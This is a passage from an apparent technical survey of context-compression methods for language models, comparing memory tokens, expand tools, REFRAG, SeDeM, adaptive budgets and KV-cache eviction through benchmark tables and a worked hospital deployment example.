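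The method also worked on texts far longer than the 4,096 tokens used in training. On multi-step questions with up to 120,000 tokens of context, the 32B model averaged 57.4%, compared with 44.0% before reinforcement learning and 53.2% for the ordinary model. Copying whole texts was already less accurate at 4,096 tokens, where ROUGE-1 fell to 0.84, so finding and restating a few sentences apparently holds up better than reproducing everything.

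With precomputed memory tokens, the 7B model produced its first token in 0.84 seconds instead of 11.2 at 120,000 tokens. The speedup is less than 16x partly because the boundary tokens around each vector reduce the actual shortening to 5.3x.

### Is the quoting what helps?

Ting and colleagues call the new behavior implicit expansion. To measure it, they counted how many of 8,000 answers contained an exact run of words from the context. These are the percentages for the 32B model:

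| Length of run | Fine-tuned | After reinforcement learning | Ordinary model, full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 30.6 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| 15 words | 6.4 | 45.4 | 10.0 |
| 20 words | 2.8 | 31.5 | 5.4 |

A run of 20 words is very unlikely to match the context by chance, so the decoder is reproducing passages from memory. It does this most on questions that need several facts, where 61.8% of answers contained such a run and 80.3% contained runs of at least eight words from two or more places in the context.

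The quoting is selective and covers only about 3% of the words in the context. Answers averaged 190 tokens, not much more than the ordinary model's 169 but 41% more than the fine-tuned model's 135. Each extra token requires another decoding step, so the repair adds computation.

Quoting may not cause the whole improvement. The published averages imply that on the five of the eight datasets that mostly ask for a single fact, the share of 7B answers with an eight-word quotation rose only from about 20% to 28%. Yet accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.7% on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and from 66.6% to 79.8% on SQuAD. The decoder must have learned something else, perhaps to read the vectors more accurately without writing them out. Blocking long quotations during generation would show how much the answers depend on them.

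Training the decoder to imitate answers that quote the relevant sentences first helps only a little. Ting and colleagues had a 72B model answer questions this way from the full text and kept 50,300 of its correct answers. When they trained the fine-tuned 7B model on these instead of using reinforcement learning, its average over all eight datasets rose from 64.9% to 66.7%, compared with 72.7% with reinforcement learning. Its score fell on three of the datasets.

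The imitating model could produce quotations that looked right but contained wrong names or numbers. The examples it imitated came from a model that could read the text, so they show what a good quotation looks like but not how to extract one from a vector.

An invented quotation is worse than an ordinary mistake, because readers take quotation marks as evidence. If the original text is still stored, a program can search it for each quoted sentence and flag any that don't match.

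### Opening the original text

A system that keeps the original text can also let the decoder read parts of it. Li and colleagues gave their LCLM a tool for this. They split the context into segments of 1,024 tokens, compress each one by a factor of 16 and label it with a number. The decoder reads all the memory tokens and can then call the tool with a segment's number to get its original text. It learned to do this from about 150,000 synthetic examples based on legal documents and contracts, which made up less than 1% of its fine-tuning data.

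The test consisted of eight tasks from RULER that hide facts in a long text, with 50 questions per task at each length:

| Context length | Memory tokens only | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 80.9 | 99.4 |
| 8,192 tokens | 75.9 | 99.1 |
| 16,384 tokens | 69.6 | 95.1 |

On a larger set of questions for the same tasks, the uncompressed model averages about 99 at both the shortest and the longest length, so the tool recovers nearly everything. But the decoder could make up to 16 calls at the two shorter lengths and 32 at the longest, and the contexts had only 4, 8 and 16 segments respectively, so it could have opened the entire text. Without knowing how many calls it made, we can't tell from the scores how much memory the method saved.

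Opening a segment lengthens a short input proportionally more than a long one. At 16x compression, 16,384 tokens become 1,024 memory tokens, and each opened segment adds 1,024 positions. After 15 segments, the input is as long as the original. A context of a million tokens compresses to about 65,000 memory tokens, so opening one segment adds less than 2%. The tool therefore makes most sense for very long inputs. Storing the original text alongside the memory tokens takes almost no extra space.

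Li and colleagues argue that a model with an overview of everything can find what keyword search would miss. Their example is a bug report about a "dashboard login flow" caused by a module that doesn't mention those words. That is a good reason to want such a tool, but the RULER tasks specify what the model has to look for, so they don't show whether it would open the right module, or whether it would check a dose when the memory tokens had already made it confident of the answer.

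### Choosing before the answer begins

Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *REFRAG*, make the choice earlier. Their system answers questions from retrieved passages. It turns each chunk of k tokens into one vector, and a small trained policy picks some chunks to enter the decoder as ordinary tokens instead. If it expands a fraction p of the chunks, each expanded chunk takes k positions and each of the others takes one, so the overall ratio is

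k / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 16, expanding one chunk in fifteen halves the compression ratio to 8x. The system has to store the original text and, to get the full speedup, the vectors too. With a context of 16,384 tokens and k = 16, REFRAG produced its first token 16.5 times faster than the uncompressed model when the vectors were already computed, and 8.6 times faster when the encoder had to run first.

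Lin and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with lower perplexity on the following text as the reward. It did better than choosing chunks at random or by how surprising their words were. A model that compressed at 16x, but expanded enough chunks to bring the overall compression to 8x, also did better than a model trained to compress everything at 8x, which is a good reason to mix vectors and text. But these comparisons all measure perplexity, which hardly changes if the model gets a single dose wrong. And because the policy chooses chunks before the decoder starts writing, it can't expand another one if it becomes necessary later in the reasoning.

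### Expanding vectors into more vectors

*SeDeM* cuts the context into segments of 128 tokens and, in place of the original text, stores each segment as 32 vectors from a middle layer of the language model, a storage ratio of 4x. It scores each segment against a question by finding the stored vector that best matches each word of the question and adding up the match scores. A small network then expands each vector in the best segments into four, and the decoder takes in the results at one of its middle layers.

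The decoder therefore gets each selected segment at full length, as 128 positions, but only the layers above that point process them. The 4x ratio applies to storage, and the decoder's saving comes from leaving segments out. If the system stored plain text instead, the decoder would have to process it from the first layer.

Expansion seems to help a lot. With Llama-3.2-3B, F1 on HotpotQA was 49.4 with expansion and 29.7 when the decoder took the compressed vectors directly as input. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, the scores were 26.7 and 18.1. The versions without expansion also could not use the reconstruction and distillation losses, so expansion may not account for the whole difference.

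Selection was less successful. With the 1B model on HotpotQA, reading only the two best segments gave an F1 of 50.9, with the first token after 47 milliseconds. Expanding every segment gave 59.2, with the first token after 50 milliseconds, so selection lowered F1 by about eight points and saved almost no time. The score also fell from 31.6 to 22.6 on a RULER question-answering task as the context grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, while the full-text score stayed at 49.4.

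The 3B model scored 66.3 on HotpotQA when it got two retrieved passages as plain text, compared with 58.3 when it got *SeDeM*'s vectors. Plain text is the better choice when it is available and speed isn't critical. The selector also needs training data labeled to show which passages contain the evidence, and many applications don't have those labels.

The four ways of recovering detail differ mainly in what they keep and when they choose:

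| Method | What the system stores | When it chooses | What the decoder gets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting from memory | Memory tokens | While answering | Its own reconstruction | Reinforcement learning, longer answers |
| Expand tool | Memory tokens and text | While answering | Original text | 1,024 positions and a tool call per segment |
| REFRAG | Vectors and text | Before answering | Original text | k positions instead of one per expanded chunk |
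| *SeDeM* | Middle-layer vectors | Before answering | Reconstructed vectors | 128 positions in the upper layers per segment |

### Compressing the model's own reasoning

A decoder that quotes and reasons at length fills its cache with its own output. Li and colleagues therefore also compress the text that the model is writing, but leave the problem it is solving uncompressed. Once the model has generated 768 tokens, the encoder turns the oldest 512 into 32 memory tokens and leaves the latest 256 as they are. This repeats after every further 512 tokens. A solution of 4,864 tokens ends up as 288 memory tokens, from nine compressed blocks, plus 256 plain tokens.

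On the 5,000 problems of the MATH test set, accuracy was 90.5% with this method and 92.5% without it, a net loss of 97 problems. The average length of the cache fell by a factor of 3.1, and its average peak fell by a factor of 3.6. These factors are well below 16 because recent text stays uncompressed and solutions shorter than 768 tokens aren't compressed at all. The largest peak fell by a factor of 7.9, but that figure depends on the longest uncompressed solutions, which reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

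Fine-tuning had trained the decoder to do this. It is less clear how much the decoder relies on the compressed steps, because Li and colleagues didn't compare the method with simply deleting old reasoning. A solution often restates the results it still needs, so the decoder may not need the compressed steps. That comparison would be useful before anyone applies the method to tasks where an early detail matters much later, such as a long coding session.

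### What remains untested, above all language and format

Most of these repairs target lost or confused facts, and none of them has a published test on wrong-language output:

| Repair | What the tests cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Confused names and numbers, questions that need several facts | Required formats, compressed instructions |
| Expand tool | Exact facts hidden in a text | Facts that the model doesn't know it is missing |
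| Selective expansion in REFRAG | Prediction of the following text | Whether the expanded chunks correct wrong answers |
| *SeDeM* | Evidence for question answering | Summaries and other tasks that need the whole text |
| Compression of reasoning | Math solutions | Long tasks with tools, required formats |

The reinforcement learning tests also contain no questions about facts that contradict common knowledge, so it is unclear whether the method prevents knowledge overwriting. A decoder that reconstructs a sentence from memory could still write "in the evening" where the letter has "in the morning". The expand tool would correct this only if the decoder opened that part of the letter.

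The LCLMs were also tested in Chinese, where compression lowered their scores more than in English. On five Chinese tasks from LongBench, the average fell from 46.5 with the full text to 31.4 at 16x compression, while the average on the English and code tasks fell from 45.3 to 38.3. At 4x, the Chinese average fell to 39.7, but the English and code average didn't fall. It isn't clear from the scores whether the model misread the text or answered in the wrong language. Li and colleagues didn't test the expand tool in Chinese. Ting and colleagues included Chinese web text in pretraining, but all eight of their question-answering datasets are in English.

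REFRAG did poorly on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. A LLaMA model fine-tuned on the same data got 29.2% exactly right with one passage, while REFRAG got 3.3% with eight passages at 8x compression. Always answering "yes" would score much higher, so most of REFRAG's answers were probably in a format the scoring program rejected. Lin and colleagues don't explain the drop. REFRAG did better than LLaMA on several other datasets in the same comparison, so a good average could easily hide this failure.

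Reinforcement learning could in principle repair both problems. Unlike in ordinary training, the decoder writes the whole answer itself and one reward covers all of it, so a wrong first word isn't averaged out. In the earlier example, the decoder begins a French translation with "Le" only 20% of the time. If the first word settles the language, about 3 of 16 attempts come out in French. With a reward for the right language, those three would get an advantage of 2.08 and the rest −0.48, which would push the decoder strongly toward French.

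Ting and colleagues' judge checks only whether an answer means the same as the reference, so a correct answer in the wrong language might still get the full reward. A builder would have to add automatic checks for language and format, and use training questions that provoke the failure often enough. If only 1 answer in 100 comes out in the wrong language, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no such answer, and the decoder learns nothing about language from them.

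Compressed instructions are a problem for the expand tool as well. When a user asks for an account number, the question is a cue for the decoder to look it up. But if a compressed segment contains "always answer me in German" and the latest message is in English, the message contains no cue to expand that segment.

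## Choosing what to compress and how far

The simplest way to avoid many of these failures is to compress less, or to leave the most important text uncompressed. How far a builder can compress depends on the task, the text and the number of questions the model will answer from each memory, and very little on how much a vector can store.

### How much one vector can hold

Using the earlier figures of 65,536 bits per vector and at most 17 bits per token, one vector could in principle hold about 3,855 tokens. At 16x compression it holds only 16 tokens, which need at most 272 bits, or 0.4% of its capacity.

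Ordinary text needs even less, because a language model can predict much of it. At a perplexity of 5, the model needs an average of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, to identify each token. *AdaMem* cites a 2025 experiment in which Kuratov and colleagues stored text in a single vector at ratios approaching 1,500x. They found that the limit depends more on the amount of uncertainty to be resolved than on the length of the text. At 2.3 bits per token, 1,500 tokens take about 3,500 bits, or 5% of the space.

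But Tarasov and colleagues' experiments showed that a decoder may be able to do little with such a vector apart from copying. Practical compression ratios are limited by how much an encoder can write in one pass and how much of that the decoder can use.

Colaco and Lahjouji treat compression as a rate-distortion problem, which means keeping errors as low as possible within a fixed memory size. If Q is the question, Y the answer and B the number of bits in the memory, then

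P(wrong answer) ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂(number of possible answers)

H(Y | Q) is the number of bits needed to determine the answer once the question is known. A random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits has 128 bits. If the memory supplies only 64 of them, the decoder will be wrong at least (128 − 64 − 1) / 128, or 49%, of the time. For a yes-or-no question, H is at most 1, so the formula never guarantees an error.

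A 16x memory has about 240 times the capacity its text needs, so the bound sets no practical limit if B counts raw bits. It becomes useful if B counts only the bits the decoder can recover. Nobody can calculate that number in advance, but the formula still explains why reproducing exact strings allows less compression than answering broad questions.

Colaco and Lahjouji also estimate how many extra bits a memory needs if the context is compressed before the question is known. Their estimate is H(Q), the entropy of the question, which seems far too low. Suppose a record contains 1,000 unrelated facts of 17 bits each, all equally likely to be asked about. A memory made for a known question needs 17 bits. Specifying the question takes about 10 bits, so by their estimate 27 bits would be enough when the question is unknown. But to answer any of the 1,000 questions, the memory has to hold every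 fact, which takes 17,000 bits.

### How quality falls with the ratio

The scores of Li and colleagues' LCLMs vary with the task in much the way the formula suggests:

| Task | Full text | 4x | 8x | 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of government reports | 30.6 | 30.9 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Questions about clinical records (LongHealth5) | 76.8 | 74.8 | 70.8 | 66.3 |
| Code completion across files | 60.3 | 57.6 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
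| Finding one identifier among many, 16,384 tokens | 99.8 | 95.2 | 83.6 | 34.4 |

Summary scores hardly change, but they measure word overlap and could miss factual errors. Code completion scores fall by more than a third at 16x compression. The identifier task still works fairly well at 8x but collapses at higher ratios, so a good result at one ratio doesn't reliably predict the result at the next.

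Comparisons with the full text can make compression look better than it is. The table below gives LatentPress's scores on six LongBench question-answering datasets for two kinds of adapter training.

| Decoder | Adapter trained on | Full text | 4x | 8x | 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Questions about documents | 47.9 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Questions about conversations | 47.9 | 49.9 | 37.1 | 30.3 |
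| Qwen2.5-7B | Questions about documents | 43.8 | 49.1 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Questions about conversations | 43.8 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

With training on document questions, the 14B decoder beats the full text by 10 points at 4x compression and by 4 points at 8x. The training examples came from five of the six test datasets, and the full-text decoder had no such training. When Xu and colleagues trained the adapter on conversations instead, the lead shrank to 2 points at 4x, and at 8x the compressed version trailed the full text by 11 points. The matching training therefore accounts for about 8 of the 10 points at 4x and for the whole lead at 8x. The remaining 2 points are not much more than the variation between training runs.

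Comparing the ratios with each other is fairer, because each had the same training. The 14B decoder lost 18 points from 4x to 16x compression with document training, and 20 with conversation training.

### What to leave as text

For conversations, Xu and colleagues tested which side to compress. They used LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about past chats, and gave the decoder only the chats that contained the evidence. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B:

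| User's turns | Assistant's turns | Overall ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 1x | 0.490 |
| Text | 8 tokens per vector | 4.62x | 0.476 |
| Text | 32 tokens per vector | 7.70x | 0.504 |
| Text | Removed | 9.6x | 0.217 |
| 8 tokens per vector | Text | 1.10x | 0.087 |

The differences among the first three rows are about as large as the variation between training runs, so heavier compression probably didn't help. But accuracy fell by more than half without the assistant's memory tokens.

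The drop in the last row is striking because about nine-tenths of the conversation was still plain text. Lost facts from the user can't explain all of it, because about 56 of the 500 questions ask what the assistant had said, and the decoder got only about 44 answers right in total. Compressing the user turns may have made the rest of the conversation harder for the decoder to read.

The weakness may lie partly in LatentPress itself. It scored 0.06 to 0.12 when it compressed both sides at the same rate, whereas ICAE scored 0.452 with everything compressed about 4x. But on questions about a single fact the user had stated, ICAE got 55% right, while LatentPress got 94% when it kept the user's turns as text. Keeping those turns as text is worthwhile even with a better encoder.

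The questions in LongMemEval are mostly about facts that users reveal about themselves, but in a coding session the most important text may be an error message from a tool. Li and colleagues left ordinary tool-calling, search and terminal sessions uncompressed in training, so their models got little training on compressed tool output. A builder can repeat the swap test on real conversations by compressing one kind of text at a time. Instructions and the current question should stay as text in any case.

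### Keeping some words and compressing the rest

A system can also choose individual tokens to keep. *Beyond Hard and Soft* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes HyCo2, which combines hard and soft compression. A small classifier estimates how important each token is, and the top 10% stay as text. Two adapters condense the whole passage into a few vectors. One works on consecutive groups of tokens, and the other uses learned queries that attend to the entire passage. A gate mixes their outputs, and a frozen decoder receives the result along with the kept tokens.

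On seven question-answering datasets, HyCo2 reduced an average context of 467 tokens to about 51 positions. With Mistral-7B, it got 45.0% of answers exactly right, compared with 50.5% for the full text and 38.3% for no text, so it kept 54% of the accuracy gained from the full text. HyCo2's average was lower than that of uncompressed text with all three decoders tested, although according to the paper's abstract it matches uncompressed text. EXIT, a hard compressor that extracts whole sentences, scored 44.8% with 84 tokens.

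The two parts seem to complement each other. On four of the datasets, the average score was 43.3% with both, 41.1% with only the vectors and 38.5% with only the kept words. The decoder scored 39.2% with no passages, so giving it only a tenth of the words was slightly worse than giving it none. The full system also used more positions than either part alone, which may explain some of its advantage.

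HyCo2 uses the question when it compresses, so its memory fits only that question. When Liao and colleagues removed this feature, the average score fell by only about one point, which is a small loss for a memory that can serve many questions.

### Giving each passage its own budget

A fixed ratio gives an easy passage as many memory tokens as a difficult one of the same length. *FlexComp* trains one encoder to compress 510-token chunks into 1, 10 or 34 memory tokens, choosing the number at random for each fine-tuning example. Across three compressor designs built on a 1B model, the shared encoder scored within 1.3 F1 points of encoders trained for a single number of memory tokens, and sometimes higher.

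The paper compares two ways of choosing how many memory tokens to use. The first, a cascade, compresses the text into one memory token, generates an answer and averages the log probability of the answer's tokens. With a threshold of −0.2, it accepts the answer if the tokens' geometric mean probability is at least about 82%. Otherwise it compresses the text again into 10 memory tokens, and then 34 if necessary. The second uses a small predictor to choose the number from the text alone, before compression. The table shows F1 with an 8B model.

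| Budget | Familiar datasets | New datasets | Average memory tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 34 | 68.1 | 54.0 | 34 |
| Always 10 | 62.0 | 47.4 | 10 |
| Always 1 | 51.3 | 38.7 | 1 |
| Cascade, strictest setting | 67.9 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| Cascade, loosest setting | 66.8 | 53.0 | 16.1 |
| Predictor | 67.7 | 53.3 | 14.2 |

The predictor used 58% fewer memory tokens than the largest budget and scored less than a point lower. In the 1B experiments, randomly assigning the same mix of budgets scored about 5 points lower than using the predictor, so the predictor identifies texts that need fewer memory tokens.

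*FlexComp* reports an average compression ratio of 183x for the predictor with the 8B model, but this is the mean of the individual inputs' ratios, and every input with one memory token counts as 510x. Dividing 510 by the average of 14.2 memory tokens gives 36x, which is a better guide to memory use. The paper has no full-text baseline. Its adaptive methods perform close to the 15x memory, but they can't restore information that the 15x memory has lost.

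More memory tokens didn't always help. Among the familiar questions that a 1B model could answer with at least one budget, a single memory token did better than 34 about 12% of the time. When asked where a film was shot, the decoder correctly answered "Morocco" from one memory token but "Hollywood" from 34, although the text never mentions Hollywood. *FlexComp* argues that larger memories preserve details that can mislead the decoder. Chance probably explains some of these reversals too, since any two encoders will disagree on some questions. Training two encoders with the same budget would show how often that happens.

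*AdaMem* divides one budget among 25 retrieved passages. Its encoder reads each passage together with the question and produces both memory tokens and a relevance score. The system rescales the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Passage i then gets

mᵢ = B × exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

memory tokens, rounded so that the total stays at B. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. Suppose three passages have scores of 1.22, 0 and −1.22 and share 27 memory tokens. An even split gives each of them 9. With τ = 1 they get 19, 6 and 2, and with τ = 0.5 they get 25, 2 and 0.

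The comparison below is with OSCAR, a similar compressor that divides the budget evenly. The scores are the percentage of outputs that contain a correct answer.

| Dataset | No text | Full text | OSCAR, 64x | *AdaMem*, 16x | *AdaMem*, 64x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.9 | 84.4 | 77.1 | 84.0 | 83.3 |
| PopQA | 26.5 | 60.2 | 49.8 | 61.6 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA | 32.3 | 51.5 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 44.2 |

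At 64x compression, the uneven split kept 62% of the benefit of the full text on HotpotQA, compared with 21% for the even split. *AdaMem* still fell well short of the full text, probably because HotpotQA questions need facts from several passages.

At 16x compression, *AdaMem* answered in 192 milliseconds, compared with 667 for the full text. But its peak memory use was higher, at 56.4 GB against 53.5 GB, because it creates a full set of candidate vectors for every passage before choosing among them. It also has to compress the passages again for each new question, so it suits a search system that retrieves different passages every time, but not a record that people will query repeatedly.

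### Eviction, summaries and smaller models

There are also simpler alternatives to memory tokens. Li and colleagues compared their LCLMs with several methods that shrink the KV cache of the same 4B decoder. KVzip keeps the cache entries that help the model repeat the context. Attention Matching builds a smaller cache that behaves like the original, and SnapKV keeps the entries that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt.

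| Method | LongHealth5, 4x | RULER 16,384, 4x | LongHealth5, 16x | RULER 16,384, 16x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory tokens | 74.8 | 90.9 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| KVzip | 76.0 | 93.9 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| Attention Matching, slower version | 73.5 | 82.0 | 72.8 | 42.0 |
| SnapKV, given the question | 75.8 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 62.0 |
| SnapKV, without the question | 26.0 | 36.3 | 10.5 | 18.3 |

The full text scores 76.8 on LongHealth5 and 93.5 on RULER. On accuracy alone, KVzip is a better choice than memory tokens at 4x, and several methods beat memory tokens on LongHealth5's clinical questions at 16x. One of them, SnapKV, almost matches the full text on those questions when it is given the question, but the resulting cache may be useless for the next question. Memory tokens do better on RULER at 16x. On GSM8K, where the whole prompt is a short math problem, they get 81% correct at 16x, against 31% for the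 best cache method.

The main advantage of LCLMs is that they take less time and memory. Cache compression methods first build the full cache, so a higher ratio doesn't make compression faster or reduce its peak memory. With 512,000 tokens, the 16x LCLM needed 23 GB, while every cache method failed on a GPU with 141 GB, nearly all for lack of memory. KVzip also removes different entries in different attention heads. Standard serving software can't free the memory those entries occupied, so the smaller cache may save no memory in practice.

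Text summaries did badly on LongMemEval, scoring 0.184 with Qwen2.5-7B at about 12x compression. In a separate timing test, writing a summary took 407 to 645 milliseconds per conversation, compared with 43 for LatentPress.

Another alternative is to have a smaller model read the full text. On LongHealth5 at 64,000 tokens, the 16x LCLM answered 66% of the questions correctly and produced its first token in 0.21 seconds, including the time to encode the text. Qwen3-0.6B answered 33% correctly and took 0.97 seconds, and Llama 3.2 1B answered 23% and took 0.81 seconds. The small models process all 64,000 positions, while the LCLM's larger decoder processes about 4,000. But the LCLM's two models have 4.6 billion parameters in total, which take about 9 GB of memory. Qwen3-0.6B takes 1.2 GB, so it may be the only one of the two that fits on a phone.

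### A decision for a 64,000-token record

Suppose a hospital wants to answer questions about 64,000-token patient records. It keeps 4,000 tokens as text, including the medication list, the allergies and the latest letter, and compresses the other 60,000. The cache sizes below use the earlier figure of 128 KiB per position. The accuracy column repeats the LongHealth5 scores, which come from a 4B decoder with all the documents compressed, so they are only a rough guide.

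| Ratio | Memory tokens | All positions | Cache | Records in 40 GiB | LongHealth5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0 | 64,000 | 7.8 GiB | 5 | 76.8% |
| 4x | 15,000 | 19,000 | 2.3 GiB | 17 | 74.8% |
| 8x | 7,500 | 11,500 | 1.4 GiB | 28 | 70.8% |
| 16x | 3,750 | 7,750 | 0.9 GiB | 42 | 66.3% |

The hospital should start with 4x compression, which saves 5.5 GiB per record and loses 2 points. Going to 8x saves another 0.9 GiB but loses 4 more points, and going from there to 16x saves 0.5 GiB and loses another 4.5. Each doubling saves less memory than the one before, but the losses don't shrink. If GPU memory isn't scarce and few people use the system, the full text is better than 4x.

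From the earlier checklist, four tests matter most before release:

1. With another patient's memory, accuracy must fall to about the level with no record.
2. The 4x version must beat a plain-text version that keeps only the latest 19,000 tokens.
3. On doses, allergies, dates and negations, it must make no more errors than the full text does. Even 300 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of 1%.
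4. Its answers must be in the required language and format as often as they are with the full text.

If the system fails only the third test, the hospital can have the model consult the original text for such questions, for example through an expand tool. If it fails the second test, the encoder isn't worth running.

A small encoder saves compute from the first question. At two operations per parameter per token, ignoring attention, a 4B decoder needs 2 × 4 billion × 64,000, or 512 trillion, operations to process the full record. With compression, a 0.6B encoder needs 72 trillion operations for the 60,000 tokens it compresses and the decoder needs 152 trillion for its 19,000 positions, a total of 224 trillion, which is less than half. If the encoder were as large as the decoder, the first question would take 632 trillion operations. Compression would then save compute only from the second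 question, when the total for both questions would be 784 trillion operations, compared with 1,024 trillion without compression.

These figures assume that the decoder processes the record again for each question. If the hospital keeps the full-text cache between questions, compression saves prefill only on the first question. It still saves memory, and the decoder has less cache to read for each token it generates.

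Training a separate cache for each record is much harder to justify. Li and colleagues put the training time for a good Cartridge for an 8B model at about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or 14,400 GPU-seconds. If the Cartridge saved 5 GPU-seconds per question, it would take 2,880 questions to make up that time, far more than most patient records will ever get.

When a new letter arrives, the hospital can encode it separately and leave the older memory tokens as they are. If the hospital replaces the encoder or decoder, it will probably have to re-encode the whole archive, so it can't discard the original text.
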